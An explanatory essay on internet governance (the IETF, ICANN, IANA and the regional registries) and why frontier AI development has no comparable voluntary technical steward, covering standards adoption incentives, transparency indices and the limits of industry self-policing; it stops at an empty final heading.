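# Why frontier AI has no technical steward like the IETF or ICANN

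## What do the IETF and ICANN do?

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is a volunteer body that writes most of the internet's protocols, the rules by which computers format and exchange data. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a Californian non-profit that coordinates the internet's names and numbers, so that a domain name or network address means the same thing everywhere. Five regional registries hand out addresses in their own parts of the world. None of these bodies is a government, and the law generally doesn't require networks to follow them, but most network operators do.

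### One web request, step by step

When someone types www.wikipedia.org into a browser, the browser first has to turn the name into an IP address, a number such as 192.0.2.53, because computers on the internet find each other by number. It does this through the domain name system (DNS), a directory spread over many servers, which exchange queries and responses in a format that the IETF wrote.

A lookup works through the name from right to left. The root zone, at the top of the system, is the single list of every top-level domain (.org, .com, .fr and so on) and the servers responsible for each. ICANN manages this list as part of its list-keeping work, which goes by the name Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). Twelve organisations run the root servers that answer queries from the list (IANA, 2015). To find the address of wikipedia.org, a lookup server, usually the internet provider's,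 queries a root server for the location of the .org servers, then the .org servers for the location of Wikipedia's own name servers, which supply the address. The lookup server can usually skip some of these steps because it has saved the answers from a previous lookup.

The address is useful only if nobody else has it. IANA therefore allocates large blocks of addresses to the regional registries, which pass smaller blocks on to network operators. According to RIPE NCC, the registry for Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia, the global list shows it as responsible for 185.0.0.0/8, the roughly 16.8 million addresses that begin with 185. Each large network also gets an identifying number from its registry, which it uses when it announces to neighbouring networks which addresses it can deliver to. The machines between Lyon and Wikipedia use those announcements to work out where to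 send the request next.

The rest uses IETF protocols, which are layered on one another. The Internet Protocol (IP) puts an address on each packet of data. TCP puts the packets back in order and resends the lost ones, TLS encrypts the connection, and HTTP carries the request for the page and the reply. Web servers listen for unencrypted requests on port 80, and a server that cannot find a page sends back the code 404, because everyone who writes such software works from the same published tables. In 2015 ICANN kept more than 2,800 of these tables. The browser then displays the page, which is in HTML, a format that other groups maintain.

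### How an IETF standard comes about

An IETF standard starts as an Internet-Draft, which anyone may write on any subject they think relevant, according to the IETF's introduction for newcomers. The draft has no official standing and expires after six months unless someone updates it. If enough people take an interest, a working group adopts it. A working group is essentially a public mailing list with a chair and a defined task, and its members revise the text, often for years.

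The group decides by rough consensus, which depends on whether it has considered and answered objections, rather than on the size of the majority. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) gives an example in which a group leans towards protocol X, but an engineer objects that X is a hack and protocol Y is cleaner. Others agree that Y is more elegant, but they already have a lot of code similar to X, and an untested design would put interoperability (the ability of systems from different makers to work together) at risk. If the chair judges that the group has considered and answered the objection, the chair can declare rough consensus even if the engineer still objects. If the group has just shouted the engineer down, the chair cannot declare it, however many people support X. Resnick concludes that a hundred people for and five against might not be rough consensus, while five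 for and a hundred against could be. Chairs sometimes gauge opinion by asking each side to hum, partly as a reminder that nobody is voting. Participants can appeal against the chair's ruling.

Resnick wrote partly to complain that, by 2014, more and more IETF decisions were hard to distinguish from votes, and that groups quite often let the majority win without addressing the minority's concerns. The procedure depends heavily on chairs with good technical judgement, and many chairs had little experience leading large groups of volunteers.

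When a working group has finished a draft, it sends it to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), the committee of directors who oversee the IETF's technical areas. Under *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996), the IESG then announces a "Last-Call" to the whole IETF, and anyone may comment. This period lasts at least two weeks, or four if no working group stands behind the draft. The IESG then judges the draft's technical quality and can commission an outside review. It does not have to follow the working group's recommendation. If it approves the draft, the RFC Editor publishes it as a numbered Request for Comments (RFC), a name that dates from 1969 and was chosen to sound informal. Not every RFC is a standard, as the series also includes procedural rules and failed experiments.

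The IETF's best-known motto, from a 1992 talk by the computer scientist David Clark, pairs rough consensus with "running code". *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) says that the IETF required working implementations along with protocol proposals. That describes the IETF's culture better than its written rules. Standards now have two levels, Proposed Standard and Internet Standard, while Bradner's 1996 text had a third between them. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a May 2026 draft revision of the rules, keeps the old provision that a Proposed Standard does not usually need any implementation, though having one is a strong argument in its favour. Only an Internet Standard must have substantial use in practice. The draft also drops Bradner's old warning to treat Proposed Standards as immature, and describes them as fit to deploy.

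*A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) defines a standard as the IETF's agreed account of how to do something, for those who want to do it. The IETF neither requires anyone to use the standard nor checks whether they do. It expects only that a company claiming to follow the standard follows it as written.

### Who takes part and who leads

The IETF has no members. More than 7,000 people a year write a draft, join a mailing list discussion or come to one of the three annual meetings, and they pay only to attend meetings. They take part as individuals, even when an employer pays for their time, and governments have no reserved seats or delegations. According to Alvestrand, this is because the work goes best when it centres on people rather than companies or states.

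The IETF is an open body with no membership roll, so it cannot easily elect its leaders. Instead, a Nominating Committee (NomCom) chooses candidates each year for about half the seats on the IESG and on the Internet Architecture Board, which looks after the internet's overall design. *IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process* (Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood) sets out the rules. The committee has ten voting members, drawn at random from volunteers, with no more than two from the same employer. It proposes one candidate for each seat, and another body must confirm the choice. The Architecture Board confirms candidates for the IESG, and the trustees of the Internet Society, the IETF's parent organisation, confirm candidates for the Architecture Board.

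The draw is public, including the calculation. On 8 July 2026, the IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Volunteer Selection Process* (2026) named four lotteries, in New Zealand, the United States, Europe and Western Australia, whose upcoming results would decide the draw. Once the results were in, the committee's chair joined the winning numbers together, ran them through a hash function (a formula that turns any text into a number that looks random) and used the output to pick names from a pool of 168. Anyone with the list and the lottery results can repeat the calculation. In the IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 9/10 Volunteers* (2026), five of the first thirteen names belong to people from Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker. The chair kept two of them and passed over the other three because of the cap, without which Huawei would have had four of the ten seats.

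A determined company could still try to fill the pool with its own volunteers. People qualify if they have attended three of the last five meetings, or have recently chaired a working group or written at least two RFCs. Online attendance now counts, and Duke (2023), in *Nominating Committee Eligibility*, concedes that this cuts the cost of making a volunteer eligible from three trips to almost nothing. Duke calculated that, against 300 honest volunteers and with no cap, an attacker would have to supply 365 people for a better-than-even chance of six seats. With the cap, no company could win a majority alone, and three companies working together would need 771 people between them. The pool in 2026 was little more than half as large as the one in Duke's example, so an attacker would need fewer people, but a few hundred unfamiliar volunteers would still be hard to miss.

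Leaders can also be removed before their terms end. Twenty people who qualify for the NomCom can petition to recall a leader, again with no more than two signatures per employer. A new committee, chosen in the same way as the NomCom, then investigates and can remove the leader with three quarters of the votes cast. The president of the Internet Society appoints the committee's chair but may not judge the petition.

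### ICANN, IANA and the regional registries

Both organisations grew out of ARPANET, a research network that the US Defense Department opened in 1969. Bucknall and colleagues recount that its first protocol for communication between host computers came from an informal group of graduate students rather than from officials or contractors. TCP/IP replaced that protocol in January 1983, and the IETF became a separate task force in January 1986. Meanwhile, Jon Postel, a computer scientist who worked for much of this time at the University of Southern California, kept the lists of what the network's numbers meant, almost single-handedly for years.

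By the late 1990s the internet was a commercial network, and lists kept by one man were an inadequate basis for it. ICANN was founded in 1998, the year Postel died, and took over the IANA functions under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. The contract gave the US government a narrow but real power over changes to the root zone. As IANA's guide describes the process in 2015, ICANN sent each proposed change to an agency of the department. The agency checked that ICANN had followed its procedures, then authorised Verisign, the company that distributes the root zone file, to make the change. The United States let the contract lapse on 1 October 2016, and no government has approved changes to the root zone since.

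IANA still has the same functions, which it lists as domain names, number resources and protocol assignments. Most of the work is clerical, such as recording that a country's domain has new servers. In 2014 the root zone changed about 62 times a month. IANA's staff do not decide what can be a domain name or who should run one. Separate forums within ICANN set policy for domains such as .com and for country domains such as .fr, and the IETF makes the rules for protocol numbers.

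Five regional registries (ARIN in North America, LACNIC in Latin America and the Caribbean, AFRINIC in Africa, APNIC in the Asia-Pacific region, and RIPE NCC) hand out IP addresses. Each is a non-profit membership organisation that follows rules written by its regional community in a process open to anyone. ICANN can ratify a global policy only after all five regions reach consensus on identical wording.

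None of these bodies carries the public's internet traffic or polices its content. Telecom companies, universities, cloud providers and governments own the cables and routers. The IETF says in its introduction that it does not aim to "control, or even patrol" the internet. ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* bar it from regulating online services or their content beyond its narrow mission, and state that it holds no regulatory authority from any government. ICANNWiki's *ICANN Bylaws* dates these provisions to October 2016, the month American oversight ended. Courts, police and hosting companies handle complaints about fraudulent shops or libellous articles.

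### Frontier AI

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to what a user types. In training, the developer's computers run the model on enormous quantities of text and other data and adjust the weights a little at a time to improve its output. Training the largest models takes data centres full of specialised chips and much unpublished know-how, but copying the finished weights is easy by comparison. Running the model requires the weights, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can do it.

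Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three keep the weights of these models on machines they control and sell access to the models. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. The best of these come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Alibaba, and are some months behind the leading models.

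AI companies share some protocols, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI agents to outside tools and which Anthropic handed to a foundation in December 2025. But these protocols cover only how a finished model connects to other software. Each developer largely decides for itself, within the law, how to train a frontier model, how to test it for dangerous abilities and when it is fit for release. No body has written technical standards for these decisions that developers follow the way networks follow the IETF's.

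A technical steward is a body that writes or maintains a field's common technical rules, and people follow it mainly because it is competent and useful, not because the law compels them. The IETF is one, and ICANN and the regional registries are stewards for internet names and numbers. Why does frontier AI have no such body, and could any of the organisations now working on AI standards and testing become one?

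## Why do networks follow bodies that cannot compel them, and when do they not?

A network follows the IETF's standards without being forced to because it needs to exchange data with other networks and can do so only by using the same protocols. This reason doesn't apply when a standard mainly protects somebody else, and adoption can then take decades. Two small games with illustrative numbers show the difference.

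### Two games

Suppose a network's benefit from a connection standard is 10 times the share of other networks that use it, minus 2 for adopting it. If 90% of the others already use it, a network that joins gets 10 × 0.9 − 2 = 7. If it stays with the other 10%, which use an incompatible standard, it gets 10 × 0.1 = 1, so it joins without being told to.

If a newer standard has a 5% share, a network that switches to it gets 10 × 0.05 − 2 = −1.5, while one that stays with the other 95% gets 9.5. This is true even if the newer standard is much better designed. Switching becomes the better choice only when the newcomer's share, s, exceeds 60%, the point at which 10s − 2 = 10(1 − s). A standard becomes more valuable as more people use it, which economists call a network effect. This effect protects whichever standard is ahead, along with the body that maintains it.

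In the second game, ten networks can each adopt a security measure that costs the adopter 4 and gives every network, including the adopter, a benefit of 1. Adopting leaves a network 3 worse off whatever the others do, although the group as a whole gains 10 − 4 = 6 from each adoption. If all ten adopt, each gains 6, compared with 0 if none do, but a network that skips the measure while the other nine adopt it gains 9.

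In this game, adoption does not become self-sustaining at 60% or any other level, because most of the benefit is an externality, meaning that it goes to people other than the adopter. Someone has to lower the cost of adopting below 1 or raise the cost of refusing above 3, and a well-written standard does neither.

### TCP/IP against OSI

In the 1980s, TCP/IP's main rival was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a complete set of networking standards from the committees of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). OSI had nearly all the official support. According to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), almost every government opposed the internet protocols, which they saw as non-standard American technology. IEEE Spectrum's *OSI*, by the historian Andrew Russell, lists IBM, Digital Equipment and the European Economic Community among OSI's backers. Even the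 US Defense Department, which had paid for TCP/IP, accepted a 1985 recommendation to move to OSI.

In 1988 the US Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to buy OSI products. Under *FIPS 146-1*, issued by the government's standards institute, NIST, the requirement applied to network purchases from 15 August 1990. The order had little effect on what people ran. Many administrators kept their TCP/IP networks going because it covered only what agencies bought, according to a history of the mandate quoted in *GOSIP & compliance* (Purvy, 2022). In May 1995, NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* removed the requirement and listed the IETF among the bodies whose standards agencies could use.

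TCP/IP prevailed over OSI partly because it had a head start. The internet engineer Noel Chiappa thought Russell's account dwelt too much on committee procedure. Chiappa (2013), in *OSI*, argued that TCP/IP's existing users mattered a great deal, because a bigger network offers more people to communicate with. Bucknall and colleagues recount that by the early 1990s, many of the ISO committees working on OSI were organizing their own work by email over TCP/IP.

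TCP/IP was also free. The University of California, Berkeley, had built it into its version of the Unix operating system with money from ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. A company that wanted to build OSI equipment first had to buy the standards from ISO on paper, one copy at a time. Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, told Russell that OSI was the more complete and elaborate design but was expensive, while TCP/IP was available to load.

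Thaler and Aboba (2008), in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, found the same pattern in case studies for the Internet Architecture Board. A protocol's early success depended most on meeting a real need and benefiting early adopters before everyone else had joined. Open code and open specifications came next, and technical quality mattered surprisingly little. IPX, a rival protocol from the software company Novell, arguably had a better initial design than the internet's IPv4, but its code was closed. They add that many successful protocols would fail the IETF's technical review today.

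TCP/IP also had a mandate, so its success was not simply a case of a voluntary standard beating a compulsory one. On 1 January 1983, ARPA stopped supporting the ARPANET's old protocol, and its contractors had to adopt TCP/IP or lose their connection. ARPA controlled the whole network and could turn off the old protocol, and there were few enough computers for everyone to change on one day. Seven years later, the Commerce Department controlled only purchasing, and TCP/IP was already running. In terms of the first game, ARPA could push its standard past the 60% mark by decree, while the Commerce Department was trying to draw people away from a standard that already had the users. Private companies then did much of the work of spreading TCP/IP. *The Business of Internetworking* (2022) gives a large part of the credit to start-ups such as 3Com and Cisco, which sold equipment to big organisations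 that wanted their computers connected.

The IETF's authority was more a result of this success than a cause of it. Many of the protocols in Thaler and Aboba's study, including the web's protocol, HTTP, began outside the IETF, which standardised and improved them once people were already using them.

The IETF's approval does not guarantee adoption either. Multicast, a method for sending one stream of data to many receivers at once, had open code, an open specification and an open process, but it still failed between networks. Every router on the path had to support it, so network operators paid for the change while the benefit went mainly to the applications. Some operators also charged by the amount of data, so multicast would have cut their customers' bills. Application developers instead built a cruder system that sent a separate copy to each receiver and needed no one else's help.

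### Upgrades that almost nobody wanted to pay for

The internet's engineers later found themselves in OSI's position. In 1992, some of their leaders suggested adopting an OSI protocol to fix the coming shortage of addresses. Hundreds of engineers protested at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and then replaced those leaders. The IETF instead wrote IPv6, its own successor to IPv4, and standardised it in 1998.

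IPv6 has vastly more addresses than IPv4, but computers that use only one cannot communicate directly with computers that use only the other. Early adopters therefore had to run both, and at first they could reach hardly anyone over IPv6. Networks also had a cheaper remedy in network address translation, which lets all the devices in a home or office share one public address. It immediately helps whoever installs it, even if nobody else does. In 2013 IPv6 carried about 1% of internet traffic, according to Russell in IEEE Spectrum. Bucknall and colleagues report that it now serves around half of internet users, 28 years after the IETF standardised it.

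Security measures also have the second game's problem. In the original domain name system, lookup servers could not tell a genuine answer from a forged one. DNSSEC, which the IETF introduced in its present form in 2005, adds digital signatures to the answers. Signing gives a domain owner little protection unless lookup servers check the signatures, and server operators have little reason to check while few owners sign. Bucknall and colleagues put adoption below 10% and blame this partly on the lack of reward for acting alone.

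RPKI does something similar for the announcements that networks use to route traffic. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed statement of which network may announce it, and other networks can then reject false announcements. The network that checks announcements does the work, but much of the benefit goes to the address holder and to people trying to reach it. RPKI has only recently reached 50% coverage. The measures for IPv6, DNSSEC and RPKI count different things (users, domains and routes, respectively), so their percentages are not directly comparable, but all three technologies worked for years while a large part of the internet went without them.

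HTTPS is the exception, because sites adopted it slowly at first and then very quickly. It is HTTP with encryption, which stops anyone between a reader and a website from reading or changing the page. The technical parts were ready by 2000. Online shops used HTTPS because the payment card industry required it, but most other sites did not. A site needed a certificate, a file that confirms its identity, and certificates cost money and were hard to install. Spying on unencrypted pages also harmed visitors more than site owners. In 2017, half of the most popular websites still used plain HTTP by default.

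By then, several outsiders had begun to change the payoffs. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that opened to the public in 2015, gave away certificates and automated their installation. According to its parent organisation, ISRG (2025), it issued its millionth certificate in March 2016 and was issuing a million a day by September 2018. Reducing the expense and effort of adoption to almost nothing, as Let's Encrypt did, is the first way out of the second game.

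Browser makers made it harder for websites to refuse HTTPS. Google's Chrome began marking HTTP sites as "Not Secure" in 2018 and made HTTPS the default in its address bar in 2021 (Decipher, *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing*, 2025). In October 2025, *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) announced that Chrome would start asking for permission before a user's first visit to any public site without HTTPS in October 2026. These warnings have no legal force, but a shop or a newspaper can lose visitors because of them.

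The US government, for its part, told all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

*A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025) reports that 39% of page loads were encrypted when Let's Encrypt began, and that more than 95% are today in many parts of the world. Google's figures are similar. HTTPS accounted for 30–45% of Chrome's traffic in 2015 (DIGIT) and 95–99% of page visits by 2020, and has plateaued since (Engadget, *Google Chrome will finally default to secure HTTPS connections starting in April*). Popular sites account for most visits, so these figures overstate HTTPS adoption among small sites.

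Credit for the spread of HTTPS is hard to divide because the causes overlapped in time. Aas, who runs the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, does not claim all of it. The federal mandate applied directly to only a small part of the web, so the free certificates and the browser warnings probably contributed most. Neither came from the IETF, whose HTTPS standard had been available for about fifteen years when Let's Encrypt opened. Chrome could put pressure on websites because it stands between them and their visitors. DNSSEC has no such gatekeeper, as the main browsers do not warn users about unsigned domains.

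### ICANN has a list and a contract

If the IETF closed, computers would go on using TCP/IP because the specification is public and the software already exists. But someone has to keep updating the DNS root zone, and everyone has to use the same version.

The Internet Architecture Board (2000) explained why in a memo on the "unique DNS root", arguing that a name works as an address only if it means the same thing to everyone who uses it. If two organisations published different lists of top-level domains, two people who clicked on the same link could arrive at different sites. The domain name system gives a computer no way to notice or resolve the conflict, so it accepts the first answer it finds. Rival publishers could avoid clashes by agreeing on rules to divide up the names, but that would create a single list again.

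The memo also concedes that operators can choose their root servers, which matters for ICANN's authority. A lookup server cannot find the root servers through the domain name system, because it needs a root server's address before it can look anything up. Its operator or software supplier has to enter the addresses beforehand. The IAB wrote that every such server in effect hands the top of the system to the root servers "of its choice". Nothing physical stops an operator from choosing servers outside ICANN's root. Several alternative roots were running in 2000, and the internet survived them largely because very few people used them. As in the first game, one root held nearly the whole share. The memo's argument shows that the internet needs one agreed list, but not who should keep it.

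Unlike the IETF, ICANN also has power through contracts. A company that wants to run a general domain such as .shop (a registry) must sign an agreement with ICANN, as must a company that sells names in such domains to the public (a registrar). If either breaks its agreement, ICANN can eventually end it, and the company loses that business. ICANN can therefore enforce commitments made by these companies, even though it cannot compel the network operators who use its list.

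ICANN has used its contracts to add duties on abuse. Since 5 April 2024, the contracts have required registries and registrars to act promptly when they have usable evidence that someone is using a domain for phishing, malware, networks of hijacked computers or similar attacks, including spam that delivers them. A registrar must take reasonable steps to stop or disrupt the attack. ICANN negotiated these terms with the companies, which approved them in a vote.

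Policing abuse is a clear case of the second game, because the registrar pays for the investigators while potential victims get most of the benefit. ICANN could write this duty into an agreement that every registrar must sign to sell general domains, whereas the IETF could only have recommended it. However, ICANN's contracts do not cover website content beyond these technical attacks, or most country domains, such as .fr and .ru.

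### Two attempts to use the root

In January 1998, Jon Postel showed how much server operators would do for someone they trusted. He still kept the internet's lists, but Network Solutions, a US government contractor, published the root zone, and twelve other root servers copied it from the company's machine. Postel emailed the operators of eight of the twelve and asked them to copy it from one of his machines instead, and all eight did. The other four belonged to NASA, the US military and Network Solutions itself.

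Users didn't notice the change because the two copies were identical, but the White House did. Ira Magaziner, President Clinton's adviser on internet policy, phoned Postel and told him to reverse it. Postel did so within about a week and described the change as a test. He had no legal power over the eight operators, who lived in several countries, yet they had made the change because he asked them to by email. The episode is very good evidence that operators will voluntarily follow a technical authority, but it also shows that a government can override that authority.

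After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke .ru, .рф and .su, the domains of Russia and the former Soviet Union. *Revitalising Global Internet Governance* (McCarthy, 2022), a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, estimates that this would have blocked around 5 million sites. RIPE NCC, which serves both countries, received a similar request about IP addresses. Both refused, saying they had to keep the internet from splitting along political lines.

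ICANN refused on principle, but refusing was also in its interest. If it had deleted .ru, Russian operators could have pointed their lookup servers at a root that still contained it, and other governments would have had a reason to prepare the same escape. ICANN's root is valuable because everyone uses it, and using it to take sides is the surest way to lose users. The case is weaker evidence of ICANN's independence from the United States, because the refusal suited American policy. McCarthy notes that within weeks Washington and 60 partners had signed a declaration in favour of a global, interoperable internet. ICANN's independence would face a harder test if an American government wanted a country removed.

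### How much of this was the United States?

Two well-known writers on internet governance emphasize opposite parts of this history. Milton Mueller, a scholar who has studied ICANN since its early years, stresses the break with state sovereignty. In a keynote speech published by the Internet Governance Project (2024), Mueller argues that ICANN, the IETF and the regional registries moved decisions from governments to private non-profits with worldwide participation. Within ICANN, governments became advisers to a private corporation, a position they hold almost nowhere else. On this view, American supervision was a large departure from the plan. The US government's 1998 policy paper set September 2000 as the date for ending it, but it lasted until 2016.

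Geoff Huston, the chief scientist of the regional registry APNIC, writes in *Internet Governance* (2025) that the internet escaped the treaty system that governs telephone networks because the Clinton administration led a coalition of friendly governments, including Australia, Canada, Japan and the EU, in support of a private body. For years, industry self-government was something of a veneer, because the Commerce Department oversaw the root zone in the background. Other countries objected to having a single state at the top of the structure, and they said so at one United Nations meeting after another. In Huston's account, Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, along with earlier leaks, used up much of the diplomatic goodwill that Washington needed to defend its role, and it gave up that role in 2016.

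Mueller and Huston agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether private bodies can keep their authority without a powerful state behind them. Mueller thinks they can, if their supporters openly defend self-government instead of hiding it behind the word "multistakeholder", which any organisation can claim by inviting enough people to a meeting. Huston is pessimistic because he sees governments bringing digital infrastructure back within their borders. He cites a hosting company's notice that Russian domain owners may have to move to providers on an official Russian list. Mueller also sees government pressure, in American moves to regulate how internet providers route traffic and in European rules for root servers and registrars.

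Huston has the better account of how the system began. An American agency paid for the free code and switched off the old protocol, an American department held the contract for the root, and an American official overruled Postel. Since 2016, however, the root zone has run without American oversight, and no rival root has drawn away a significant share of users, which is what Mueller's view predicts. The state seems to have been needed to get the arrangement through its early years, when it nearly failed. Mueller recalls that in 2002 ICANN's president called the experiment a failure and asked governments for help. It is still unknown whether the arrangement could survive a determined attack by a large state.

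### Who can hold ICANN to account?

American supervision at least made ICANN accountable to someone. McCarthy argues that none of the internet's governing bodies now faces enough outside pressure to reform. They commission reviews and collect hundreds of recommendations but struggle to carry them out, while the same founders rotate through the boards.

Sophia Bekele, whose organisation applied to run .africa, is a harsher critic. Her CircleID article *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* goes through the record of ICANN's Independent Review Process, in which outside arbitrators decide whether ICANN has broken its own bylaws. Her organisation won its case but did not get the domain. Another applicant won a ruling and $235,000 in fees, but never got .inc, .llc or .llp. In a third case, over .persiangulf, the arbitrators discovered only in January 2026 that the company bringing the claim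 had ceased to exist in 2018. Bekele's main complaint is that a claimant can win and get nothing useful. She is an aggrieved party, and no court has tried her allegations of staff misconduct, but her main complaint doesn't depend on them.

ICANN can point to its 2016 bylaws, which allow its constituent groups, acting together, to remove directors, reject budgets and block changes to the bylaws, and which make arbitrators' decisions binding as far as the law permits. Mueller, writing for the Internet Governance Project in reply to a critic, compares the review process to an independent judiciary and considers ICANN far from perfect but much better than before. The rulings on .africa and .inc both came before these reforms, so they are weaker evidence against the present system. But Bekele also cites a later case, in which the registrar Namecheap won on transparency but the contracts it had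 challenged stayed as they were. The reforms gave the community a way to punish ICANN's board but did much less for an individual who has been wronged.

Registrars and network operators have stayed with ICANN despite all this. They have no real alternative, for the same reason that a network in the first game will not leave a standard with a 95% share. ICANN's near-universal following is therefore poor evidence that it treats people well.

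### Four conditions for voluntary technical authority

The internet's history suggests four conditions under which people follow a technical body that has no legal power over them. These conditions are generalised from a few cases, and a body can manage with some of them weaker than others.

1. **Compliance pays the complier.** The organisation that bears the cost of following a rule should get enough of the benefit to cover it. TCP/IP met this condition, and multicast between networks did not. HTTPS met it only after other people had changed the price.

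2. **Breach is visible to others.** A computer that garbles TCP/IP finds out at once, because its connections fail. A network that never checks RPKI signatures can look perfectly normal to its customers. Visibility also has to reach somebody who can react, as it did when Chrome put its label in front of every visitor.

3. **The body supplies something users cannot do without.** ICANN has the root zone, and the regional registries have unique addresses. This gives them a hold over people who would rather not comply, and ICANN used it to pass on the duties against abuse. The IETF is weaker here, because anyone can copy its finished standards and leave, although a company that wants a say in the next version has to come back.

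4. **Rivals accept the body as neutral.** Competitors and hostile governments have to believe that the body will not use its position against them. This matters most for whoever keeps a list, since the keeper can strike out an entry. It matters less for a published protocol, which its author cannot take back, and TCP/IP spread through countries whose governments regarded it as an American product.

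## Why can a frontier model be built without a common standard?

A company can train and sell a frontier model without following a common standard because the model works whether or not anyone else approves of how the company made it. In February 2026, Chris McElroy, a long-standing critic of ICANN, asked whether AI needs an "IETF for Weights" if OpenAI, Google and Meta don't need interoperability to function (CircleID, *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*).

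The argument that a steward would have no power over these companies has four premises. First, a network that ignores TCP/IP loses its connection, but a model works as well or better when its developer ignores a safety standard. Second, training methods, data and the leading weights are trade secrets, unlike internet protocols, which are public. Third, unsafe training may leave no trace that an outsider can see, whereas a faulty protocol implementation fails at the first exchange. Fourth, AI's builders and the governments behind them have no common aim comparable to the connection that the internet's builders all wanted. The argument depends mostly on the first and third premises.

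### A model does not need its rivals

An internet provider that replaced TCP with its own protocol would soon lose its customers. But if an AI developer skipped a standard that required a month of tests for whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, the model would still write code and answer questions the same way, and it would reach customers a month sooner.

Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed one on 3 December 2026. If a leading developer waited 30 days and nobody else did, it would lose about a third of its lead over models that anyone can download.

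In July 2026, Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that the leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols. Doing so did not stop their models from running.

The claim that a model works *better* without safety standards is harder to defend. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported the same week that Anthropic came first in a safety ranking, although the industry as a whole did badly. In December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model in Raschka's comparison. One company at one moment is weak evidence, but it suggests that a developer can take more care than its rivals and still build the strongest model.

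Some safety work also improves the product. Customers want a model that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files, so developers have a commercial reason to train for that. They have less commercial reason to take precautions that mostly protect strangers. Someone who gets a model's help with a cyberattack has no complaint about the service, and the victim isn't a customer. The developer is then like a network in the second game, which pays for a security measure while others get most of the benefit. The argument requires only that breaking a safety standard doesn't make the model fail.

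### What developers publish and what they keep

Members of an IETF working group can debate a protocol because they all have its text, but training methods usually have no public text to debate. The most systematic evidence of this is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and other American universities have compiled since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators: 34 on what goes into a model (data, computing power, methods), 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use. One indicator is whether the developer describes its training data in enough detail for an outsider to reproduce it.

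The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the first edition's 37. The companies fell into three groups.

| Companies | Average score | Some individual scores |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 | IBM 95, AI21 Labs 66 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 | DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 | Midjourney 14, xAI 14 |

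Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, and what happened after release. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture, in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). xAI and Midjourney also disclosed nothing about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

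The fall from 58 to 41 overstates the change, because the researchers made several indicators harder in 2025. Also, only 30% of the companies they approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before, so the researchers had to assemble the information on Anthropic, DeepSeek and four others themselves. Some of the models scored, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, are now old. But some of the decline is real. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and electricity it had used for training, and in 2025 it did not.

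Wan and colleagues noticed that the five companies they scored from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all landed in the middle of the table. Their explanation is that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. That is plausible, and roughly what one would expect when disclosure affects a company's reputation but nobody needs the information to connect to anything.

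Router makers have trade secrets too, so secrecy alone doesn't separate AI from the internet. The TCP/IP specifications define what a packet looks like and how computers should respond to it, but not how Cisco builds a fast router. Internet companies publish what they must have in common and keep the rest private. Outsiders need to know very little to use a chatbot, since they send it text and get text back. Nearly everything that makes the model safe or dangerous is in the part the developer can keep private.

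*Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework* (Sabbah and Uziel, 2026) applies to AI a three-layer model of the internet that the legal scholar Yochai Benkler proposed in 2000. In Benkler's model, cables and routers form the bottom layer, protocols and software form the middle or "logical" layer, and the content and activity that users see are on top. In the AI version, chips and data centres are at the bottom, models and the software around them are in the middle, and people's uses of AI are on top. The internet's middle layer, where the IETF and ICANN work, rests on open standards such as TCP/IP. Proprietary models from a few companies dominate the middle layer of AI, although it also has open parts, including PyTorch and TensorFlow (free software for building models), ONNX (a format for moving models between programs) and MCP.

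The map puts the internet's stewards in the same layer as AI companies' most valuable property. But it can mislead, because TCP/IP is a standard that lets different products communicate, while a model is itself a product. Closed models did not replace an open protocol. Sabbah and Uziel themselves acknowledge that models might belong in a separate layer.

Trade secrets rule out some standards but not others. A standard could set out what a finished model must not do without revealing how it was trained, just as a safety inspector can crash a car without having the blueprints. A working group on training methods would be much harder to run the way the IETF runs its own, because rivals would have to publicly discuss the techniques that give them their lead.

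### An RFC for safe training

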